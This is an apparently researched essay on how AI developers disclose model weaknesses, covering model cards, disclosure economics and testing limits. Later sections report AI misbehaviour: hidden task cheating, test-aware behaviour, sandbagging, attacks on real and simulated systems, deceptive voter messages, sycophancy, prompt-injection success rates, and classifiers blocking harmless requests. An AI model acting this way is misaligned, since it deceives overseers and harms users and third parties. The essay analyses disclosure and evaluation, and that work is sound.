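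The company might prefer to fix the problem by having the chatbot refer users to an official website whenever they ask such a question. It should then test again, because the chatbot may fail to recognise some of the questions. If it still gives outdated answers, a useful entry would give the date of the test, the number of questions, the share of outdated answers and the advice to check with the election office. The warning should also appear next to the answer, because a voter with a deadline the next day will not open a system card, and "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify dates as a particular weakness.

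This case is easy because all six criteria support the same decision. The companies considered the two decisions below harder because they first had to decide whether the product needed a full document.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the card after the product

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks, but published no model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google therefore already had test results when people began to use the model. It published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

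Google's reason was that the model was still a preview. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. This policy has some merit because previews change quickly. By 9 May, Google had already revised the card to cover a second version of the model, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date.

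One objection to Google releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was that people were already relying on the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into safety later. The reporters judged that the model almost certainly fell under the White House pledge, which covers major public releases. The passage they quote from the pledge does not mention previews. When Google published the card, one governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

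In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access to a model, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

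Because a preview is unstable, a developer can reasonably skip a 100-page report, but it should still publish a short list of known failures. Google had tested the model before release, and a dated page of results would have been enough for the first day. It could have replaced the page when the model changed, as it later did with the card.

Google published the longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models in late June 2025, but its practice in 2026 looks different. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model of that name on 30 September. Google made it generally available on 13 October, the same day that a post on its safety appeared. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has several sections on independent testing, which the lawmakers had found lacking in the 2025 card. The report deals with severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss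 of control from page 13 to beyond page 90, and it may not be much more help to a reader who wants to know how often Gemini gets a date wrong.

Google also included an unflattering result in the safety report, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The company analysed a small run that was not part of any production model to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of task cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

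### GPT-4.1: no card at all

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's late card appeared, and said the models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the company would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Nolan reports that the company also argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

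The White House pledge partly supports this argument, because it covers models more powerful than the current state of the art, and OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 was not one. The argument is also reasonably strong for catastrophic risks, because if a stronger model has passed safety tests on biological weapons, a weaker one from the same company is less likely to fail them.

Users need to know a model's limitations even when the company offers a more capable one. A weaker model will usually make more mistakes, and a programmer who picks GPT-4.1 needs to know about that model's mistakes, regardless of what o3 can do. The code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023 asks companies to report the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems", and does not restrict this to the best system available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy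 group, told Nolan and Kahn a few days before the launch that the major labs had made both promises.

Some test results did become public when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on resisting prompts that people wrote to evade its safeguards. It scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same ability, where it trailed o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.71 on following the instructions of the business running a product when a user's conflict with them. A company building a customer-service bot would want to know the last two figures before choosing a model.

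OpenAI has since included lesser models in its system cards. Its GPT-5 card of August 2025 lists a successor to GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, and gives results for the secondary models in the appendix. The company has also published a card that builds on earlier ones, the GPT-5.2 update. A similar addendum would have suited GPT-4.1, with its scores and a paragraph on where it did worse than o3.

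OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the company would retire GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI made no change to the API at that time, so other companies could still sell products built on GPT-4.1 ten months after OpenAI had declined to write a system card for it.

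## Why would a company admit a weakness it could keep quiet?

OpenAI could sell GPT-4.1 without a system card, yet it publishes long cards about the faults of its other models. Since about 1980, economists have studied why sellers volunteer bad news. They wrote about boxes of fruit, diamonds, company shares and medicines, so applying their results to AI products takes some inference.

### Why silence should look suspicious

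Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can print the exact number, a minimum or nothing on the label, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

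Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Economists call the resulting process "unravelling". Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, demonstrates it with students' grades, and the same steps work for products. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If only sellers above 90 publish their quality, the silent products average 45, so buyers pay 45 for them. Every seller between 45 and 90 now does better by publishing. Once they publish, the silent products average 22.5, so the sellers between 22.5 and 45 publish too. This continues until the only seller left is the worst one, who gains nothing by publishing.

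The argument needs no competition. Grossman applies it to a monopolist who will never meet the same customer again, because that seller has the strongest motive to mislead. It does need six assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality of the product.
- Buyers know that the seller knows.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Whatever the seller discloses is true, because buyers can check it afterwards for free or the law punishes lies.
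- Buyers agree on which products are better.
- Buyers work out what silence implies, and the seller expects them to.

If all six assumptions hold, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Real sellers withhold a lot of information, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail.

### When disclosure has a cost

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) restates Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a company pays a fixed cost to disclose. This cost could be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the damage when competitors use it. Smith teaches a simple version, which gives an exact answer when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. In this version, c is the cost and T is the quality at which a seller is indifferent between disclosure and silence.

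1. Sellers below T stay silent. Their average quality is T/2, so buyers pay T/2 for a silent product.
2. A seller at T who discloses receives T and pays c, which leaves T − c.
3. This seller is indifferent, so T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 15, sellers with quality below 30 stay silent and buyers value their products at 15. A seller with quality 50 keeps 35 after disclosing, more than the 15 it would get by staying silent. A seller with quality 20 would keep only 5, so it stays silent. If the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses, because even the seller of a perfect product would keep no more than the average price for all products.

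The buyers in this market aren't fooled. They know that a product whose seller stays silent is worth between 0 and 30, and they pay the average of that range. The average price across the market is 50 whether or not anyone discloses, but 70% of sellers spend 15 each on disclosure, which averages 10.5 across all sellers. As a group, sellers would therefore do better if they could all commit in advance to silence. Verrecchia points out that companies often do better by committing to a disclosure policy before they see the information, and treats it as a puzzle that they keep the choice open.

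The predictions of disclosure models depend heavily on their details. Some models predict that more competition increases disclosure when the threat is a new competitor entering the market, while others predict that it reduces disclosure when the competitors are already there. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether a crowded AI market should make developers more open.

### When buyers do not know whether the seller has tested

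Managers may also withhold information when publishing it would not hurt the company's earnings, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. In the version that Smith and Verrecchia restate, some companies have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has not tested.

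In an example with 1,000 companies, half have tested their products. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company that has tested its product hides the result if the quality is below a threshold T.

1. The 500 untested companies are silent because they have nothing to disclose. Their average quality is 50.
2. Of the 500 tested companies, 5T fall below T and hide. Their average quality is T/2.
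3. The average quality of all silent products is (500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T), and buyers pay this amount for each.
4. A tested company at T is indifferent, so this price equals T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0.
5. The positive solution is T = −100 + √20,000, or about 41.4.

If 900 of the companies have tested, the price of a product sold without disclosure is (100 × 50 + 9T × T/2) / (100 + 9T). Setting this price equal to T gives 4.5T² + 100T − 5,000 = 0, so T is about 24.0.

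| | Half have tested | 90% have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tested companies hide results below | 41.4 | 24.0 |
| Companies hiding a result | 207 | 216 |
| Companies with nothing to disclose | 500 | 100 |
| Share of silent companies that are hiding a result | 29% | 68% |

More testing makes it harder for any one company to hide a bad result, but the number that do so hardly changes because more companies have results. Untested companies lose out because buyers suspect them of hiding bad results too. Their products are worth 50 on average, but buyers pay only 41, or 24 when testing is more common.

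Smith thinks this model suits drug trials, where investors don't know when a result will arrive. It suits company earnings less well, since managers obviously know something about them. When a company clearly has the information, he thinks a disclosure cost is the more likely reason it stays silent.

### Are buyers suspicious enough?

All of these calculations assume that buyers reason correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the market did not unravel completely.

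Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would act, and on average the senders were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have hidden bad news because they expected receivers not to infer it from their silence.

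Even a minority of trusting buyers can make silence profitable for the worst sellers. Suppose that disclosure is free and every seller knows its quality, but a quarter of buyers assume a silent product is average and pay 50. The other buyers pay T/2, as before. A silent seller then receives 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × T/2 on average. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of 20, so the worst fifth of sellers now stay silent. That share rises to a third if half the buyers are this trusting.

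The finding about feedback may apply to chatbots, although the experiment didn't involve buying them. Someone who orders a box of apples can count them the same evening, but someone who accepts a false date from a chatbot may never find out, and so has little chance to learn what the seller left out. A large business choosing an AI office assistant for its staff is in a better position because it can ask for test results before it signs a contract.

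### The incentive not to look

Mandatory disclosure could help buyers who are too trusting, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that it can backfire by discouraging companies from investigating those risks. In their model, a company doesn't initially know how much harm its product will do and can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. A mandatory rule makes it publish bad results too, which makes testing less valuable to the company, so fewer companies test.

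The market in which half the companies have tested gives a rough idea of the effect. Under voluntary disclosure, an untested company gets 41.4. If it tests, it still gets 41.4 after a bad result but gets the true value after a good one, so the test raises its price by about 17 on average. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent company has not tested, and they pay 50. A company that tests also gets 50 on average, so it has no reason to pay for the test. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a company can adjust its price to suit the result, so testing keeps some value under mandatory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

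Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers learn of bad test results, and companies that haven't tested are spared unfair suspicion. When it is voluntary, companies test more, so buyers hear good news they would otherwise have missed, and either effect can be the larger one.

The argument also depends on who pays for the harm. It holds if companies are not liable, or if they are liable only for negligence and so pay nothing when they take proper care. Under strict liability, a company pays no matter how careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk before they buy, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The exception is when buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. As long as careless buyers lose their right to compensation,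 a strictly liable company wants to disclose even bad news, because informed customers cause it fewer losses.

Governments could require companies to test their products as well as disclose what they find. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate, but they doubt that it knows enough to do so. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't require a test for a heavier rider or for how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A required test for chatbots would probably have similar gaps, since a regulator would have to pick a few of the countless kinds of question people ask.

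In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies choose how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is, so test results can't help them improve it. But AI developers test partly to find things to fix, as Microsoft did with MAI-Image-1's filter. This also gives them good reason to test even if they must publish what they find. They are probably most tempted not to look for faults they don't know how to fix, and hallucination is partly one of these.

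### Do the assumptions hold for AI products?

The table compares the six assumptions with what is known about AI products, and separates evidence from inference.

| Assumption | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the quality | Google revised its Gemini 2.5 Pro card within weeks to cover a new version | Developers often lack current results for the version on sale |
| Buyers know that the seller knows | Microsoft describes Copilot tests for unsupported statements but mentions none for accents | Buyers can't tell whether silence about accents hides a bad result |
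| Disclosure is free | Microsoft repaired a flaw in Copilot's audit log before describing it | Error rates could help competitors, and plaintiffs could quote an admission |
| Claims are true and easy to check | DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays in three attempts | Few customers run enough trials to check a published error rate |
| Buyers agree on what is better | Microsoft says that two users may disagree about how useful the same output is | A novelist may welcome the invention that a lawyer cannot use |
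| Buyers distrust silence | Many of Jin and colleagues' receivers were too trusting | Chatbot users are similar |

The evidence mostly shows that the assumptions fail, but not how much each failure contributes to what companies leave out. No one has measured the cost of publishing an error rate for an AI product, so no real figure can replace the 15 in the example above.

The theories still help distinguish one omission from another. Readers of the Copilot note know that Microsoft tests for unsupported statements, so Dye's explanation doesn't fit the missing rate. Either disclosing the rate is costly or Microsoft expects few buyers to mind that it's missing. Dye's explanation fits the omission about accents well, because Microsoft may never have measured their effect.

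An admission also loses a company fewer sales if its competitors' products share the weakness. Polinsky and Shavell gave every company in their model a different product, because otherwise news about one product would affect sales of the rest. Chatbots have much the same weaknesses. Microsoft's warning that Copilot may invent plausible falsehoods is equally true of competing products, so it is unlikely to lose Microsoft many sales. A published rate of false answers would let customers compare products, and most companies would have a higher rate than at least one competitor. This could explain why Microsoft's list has ten general warnings and no rates, although the reason could instead be that rates are hard to measure.

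Grossman's buyers would take a warning that answers may be wrong to mean the highest error rate consistent with those words, so the company would hurry to give a number. Actual users presumably don't read a disclaimer that way. Verrecchia mentions 1990 work by Fishman and Hagerty suggesting that limits on how vague a manager may be can increase the amount of information conveyed. For AI products, such a rule might require a date and a test result with each statement that the product might fail.

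When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty instead. Suppose a product is worth 100 to its buyer if it works and 40 if it fails. A full warranty pays the buyer 60 after a failure, so the buyer doesn't need to know how often failures happen. A seller who expects many failures would like to offer less, but buyers will take a partial warranty as a sign of poor quality. Microsoft's terms of October 2025 described Copilot as for entertainment only, which is close to offering no warranty at all.

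Those terms are weak evidence of poor quality, though by Grossman's reasoning they should have alarmed customers. The basic version of his warranty model assumes that the buyer can't affect whether the product fails, and that both sides can easily see when it has. But chatbot users choose the questions and decide whether to check the answers, so even a company with an excellent product might refuse to insure its users.

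### Reasons to be candid

Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that managers forecast poor results more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, may expect the disclosure to affect later sales, or may fear lawsuits if they delay bad news. The risk of lawsuits can therefore encourage companies to disclose a weakness as well as to keep quiet about it.

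In the earlier market, where half the companies have tested, a reputation for publishing every result earns a company nothing by itself. When a company with that reputation is silent, buyers believe that it hasn't tested, and they pay 50 rather than 41.4. The company therefore gains 8.6 whenever it has nothing to report, which is half the time. But about a fifth of the time it has a bad result that it could have hidden, and publishing it lowers the price by 20.7 on average. The gains and losses both come to about 4.3 per product.

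A reputation is worth having only if it brings in something more, such as customers who come back. Verrecchia cites Stocken's (2000) result that reputation can be enough to make a manager reveal everything when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. AI subscriptions involve repeated dealings, so the result could apply. But trust also makes cheating more profitable, because a trusted company that hides a bad result gets 50 for its product instead of 41.4. If reputation were a strong enough motive by itself, one might expect the largest developers to be the most open, yet their transparency scores are middling.

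Some admissions make the product more useful. Polinsky and Shavell note that customers who know about a risk can take precautions, which gives companies an extra reason to investigate and disclose it. Microsoft states that Copilot Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive. Customers who know this in advance can plan around it, rather than be annoyed to discover it halfway through a job. A company has the same reason to tell users that its chatbot gets dates wrong, since dates are easy to check. This reason doesn't apply to faults so bad that customers would stop buying, and Polinsky and Shavell expect companies to keep quiet about those.

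A warning can also work as an advertisement. If a developer announces that its model could help people break into computer systems, customers learn that the model is good at programming. In Smith's account of competition, news of a company's technical progress can also impress investors and discourage competitors. Admitting that a chatbot invents court cases has no such benefit, so developers have a better commercial reason to write about dangers that come from a model's abilities than about ordinary mistakes.

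The advertising explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the emphasis on severe risks in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Public pledges also ask developers to report on such risks, so the emphasis is not evidence that Google was advertising. Advertising doesn't explain why Google included its unflattering result on task cheating, although that result probably lost it few sales because it didn't come from a production model. GPT-4.1's poor score on StrongReject is harder to explain as advertising, because people could already use that model.

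## How can a company report a risk it does not yet understand?

In the economists' models, a company either has a test result or doesn't. Developers of AI products are often in between. A tester may have heard the product do something odd twice, or a team may know that it never tried the product with two people talking at once. Neither gives the company a failure rate to publish, but customers would want to know about both.

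### Four states of knowledge

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows how much the evidence can vary even for one feature. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. The card, dated 8 August, focuses on spoken conversation.

OpenAI measured some of GPT-4o's failures. It trained the model not to identify people by their voices, but allowed it to name the speaker of a famous quotation. In tests, the released version refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and answered 83% of those it should have answered. OpenAI could therefore tell users that the model wrongly refuses about one in six permitted requests of this kind.

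Testers saw other failures that they did not measure, so the card gives no rates for them. OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety training worked less well when the sound quality was poor, when there was background noise or an echo, and when someone interrupted the reply. Red teamers also heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent.

OpenAI also knew of gaps in its testing. It made many of its spoken test questions by running written ones through a speech synthesiser, which it says may leave out things such as tone of voice, background noise and people talking over each other. It tested the model's medical knowledge only in writing, and says further work is needed to find out whether the results apply to speech.

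A company cannot list failures that nobody has thought of, but it can describe how thoroughly it searched for them. Once someone identifies a possible failure, the company can test for it or admit that it hasn't. OpenAI states that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. They used the real phone app only in the last of four phases.

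The table suggests wording for each case, using an imaginary voice assistant.

| What the developer has | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A measured failure | "In our March test of 600 permitted requests, the assistant wrongly refused 17%." |
| A failure seen but not measured | "Testers heard the assistant ignore safety rules several times in noisy rooms. We do not know how often this happens." |
| A known gap in testing | "We have not tested the assistant with two people speaking at once." |
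| A failure nobody has thought of | None for the failure itself. "Forty people tested the assistant for three months. Report anything unexpected here." |

OpenAI tested accents using 27 English voice samples from speakers from many countries, and found that the model did only marginally worse than with its three standard voices. Readers of OpenAI's card can tell that the company measured the effect of accents but only noticed the effect of noise. Microsoft's Copilot note, by contrast, says that noise, accents and vocabulary may all affect the response. Microsoft could make the same distinction in perhaps two more sentences.

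A company can also have evidence of a failure without knowing it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Anthropic had held a record of this serious failure for about seven months but could not have disclosed it because nobody had noticed it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

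### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a company tests its chatbot 3,000 times for some dangerous failure and never sees it. The company can conclude only that the failure is probably rarer than a certain rate, not that it never happens. To calculate that rate, let p be the share of conversations in which the chatbot fails, and suppose that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations.

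1. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A company whose tests find no failures can still report a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of finding no failures would be less than 5%. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero.

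| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 1.2 billion conversations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36 million |
| 300 | 1% | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120,000 |
| 3.6 million | 0.00008% | 1,000 |

A company can run 3,000 tests, but 3.6 million is a lot if a person has to judge each reply. Testing before release therefore can't show that a failure in a very large product will happen only a small number of times.

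The rule of three also applies to tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, and the model completed none of them in 100 trials. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, so another 100 trials might produce three successes. The model also failed all ten trials on a set of machine learning tasks. The rule is only approximate for so few trials, but the exact upper bound on the success rate is still 26%.

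A perfect score is of little use without the number of tests. OpenAI writes that its safeguard against imitated voices caught 100% of meaningful deviations in internal evaluations, but does not give the number of samples with the claim. With 100 samples, the safeguard could still miss 3% of meaningful deviations, while with 10,000 it could miss 0.03%.

Even when a company gives the number, a perfect score may be partly luck. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June describes two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and initially went only to vetted partners. Anthropic gave each version 300 harmful requests about elections. Without the standing instructions used in the Claude app, Mythos 5 responded safely to all of them and Fable 5 to 99.33%, or all but two. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, but these cover other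 subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. If both versions actually fail once in 300 requests on average, each would have a 37% chance of getting through a test of this size without a failure. Anyone who read only Mythos 5's result would probably overestimate its safety.

### Why real use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests, but testers often try many variations on a few situations. Anthropic used an outside company's tool to attack its models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. The tool hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Against Mythos 5, about 36 of the 8,000 attempts (0.45%) succeeded, all in eight of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 24 scenarios would have had at least one success.

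None of the 8,000 attack attempts on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded. Counting each attempt as a test gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the success rate, but that bound applies only to the scenarios Anthropic tested. The bound for new scenarios depends on how many scenarios were tested. There were 40, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 7% of new ones.

Attackers also try more than once, which raises their chance of success. On a different set of attacks, a single attempt against Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time, while an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. A company that publishes only the single-attempt rate makes the product sound safer than it is for a customer whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day.

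Ordinary users change their habits too. In May 2025, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A test that resembled real use in 2024 might have missed a large part of it by 2025. A company can draw new test questions from recent conversations, as Anthropic did when it based its test requests about elections on patterns in real use, but those questions may still miss uses that appear later.

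### Tests that give the wrong answer

A test that resembles real use can still give a misleading result if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt in its hacking challenges. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used basic agents and made only a modest effort to improve the model's performance. More time or better tools might have produced successes in either case. Results also depend on who uses the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help on scientific tasks to people with more expertise, so a test with novices would underestimate how much it could help a chemist.

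Safety training also makes it harder to measure what a model knows, because a model that refuses a dangerous question doesn't reveal whether it could have answered. Developers therefore test versions without that training. Anthropic found that its version of Mythos 5 still considered refusing, or doing badly on purpose, in a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but it was right to disclose it, because the results would otherwise have seemed more reliable than they were.

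A test can also become too easy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. This made the company less confident that its models remained below its threshold for extra safeguards.

Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and recorded how often each model attacked someone outside the challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

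This apparent large improvement may be real, or the newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they had inferred what the researchers were looking for. They raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

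Testing can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that identifies its surroundings as fake may do things that it wouldn't do to a real person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the simulated results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The rate of these attacks could be lower on a real network, although they broke the rules of the task even in the simulation.

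Anthropic's own simulations gave very different figures for the same two Claude models. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs and Mythos 5 in roughly 80%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. These figures don't contradict the institute's 0.3% and 60%, because the tests used different scenarios and definitions of failure. But a customer who saw only one pair of figures could easily mistake them for the models' true failure rates.

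Many tests consist of one request and one reply, so they can also miss failures that occur in longer conversations. All 300 harmful election requests in Anthropic's test had this format. In June 2026 the company was still developing a test with several exchanges, but its policy experts had tried some early cases. In one, someone asked Mythos 5 for messages to voters that would seem to come from members of the local community. Its reasoning included a note that this could be deceptive, but it still wrote the messages. Anthropic published this failure, without a failure rate, alongside the perfect score from the shorter test, which would have made the model look much safer if published alone.

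Companies also change their products after testing them. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publication, partly because it had changed how one of the safeguards worked. It had also found that the model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app. A business that builds its own product on the model would not automatically get those instructions, so the model could behave worse in that product. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of launch, so the August 2024 card soon described an older version.

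### How companies put their doubts into words

A company that doesn't know whether a danger exists can act as if the danger is real. Anthropic has a threshold for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses this threshold. It treats Mythos 5 as having crossed it and applies safeguards such as classifiers and protection against theft.

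This is sensible, because an unnecessary classifier does much less harm than a weapon. But precaution has drawbacks. Anthropic says it designed Fable 5's new classifiers to catch as much as possible so that it could release the model sooner, and that it still has to make them more precise. Until it does, they will presumably block some harmless requests. Once safeguards are in place, Anthropic may also explain in less detail whether a model really crossed the threshold, because its decision no longer depends on the answer.

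Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the more demanding threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and restricted access to some biological abilities anyway. It rated the overall risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. Readers need all three parts of that rating, because "low" alone would leave out the increase and the uncertainty.

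A company's risk rating can change even when the evidence has hardly changed. Benzinga reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Without that explanation, readers might think Anthropic had measured an increase in danger.

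In other statements, companies say only that a problem may remain. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy institute IST, quotes Anthropic's description of reckless and deceptive behaviour in that model. Anthropic called the final version greatly improved, but said such behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". This disclosure is honest, but customers can't tell from it when to expect these behaviours.

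"We cannot rule out" is the most common phrase of this kind. It adds no information by itself, because no finite number of tests can rule out a rare failure. The useful information is in the reason that follows. UK AISI used the phrase after finding that two Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones. It said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested. It also said it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Readers can see from these reasons why the good result might not hold, and other researchers can see what to test next.

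Companies also need to say which risks a reassuring conclusion covers. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it edited two passages to clarify that they concerned failures similar to those it had already found in the model, "not all future alignment risks". The edit narrowed a claim that nobody could support to one that Anthropic could defend with its tests.

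### GPT-4o: a named risk and a missing test

In the August 2024 card, OpenAI warned that people might come to rely on GPT-4o emotionally. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together". OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but needed further study over longer periods. It expected the humanlike voice to increase the risk. It also suggested that talking to the model might help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships if people felt less need for human company.

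This was a good disclosure for its time. OpenAI reported what it had seen, gave an example, and admitted that it did not know the long-term effects. It said it needed more varied users and independent studies to define the risk. But it did not say when it would have a test, and the passage has no advice for users. The passage also covers attachment but not flattery.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

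The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

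The update did well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Its research on related subjects, including emotional reliance, had not become part of the release process either. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update.

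A larger trial would not have helped much, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had contributed to the problem. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in such a trial, and adding users only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. The 3/n bound does not help here because nobody was counting flattery as a failure.

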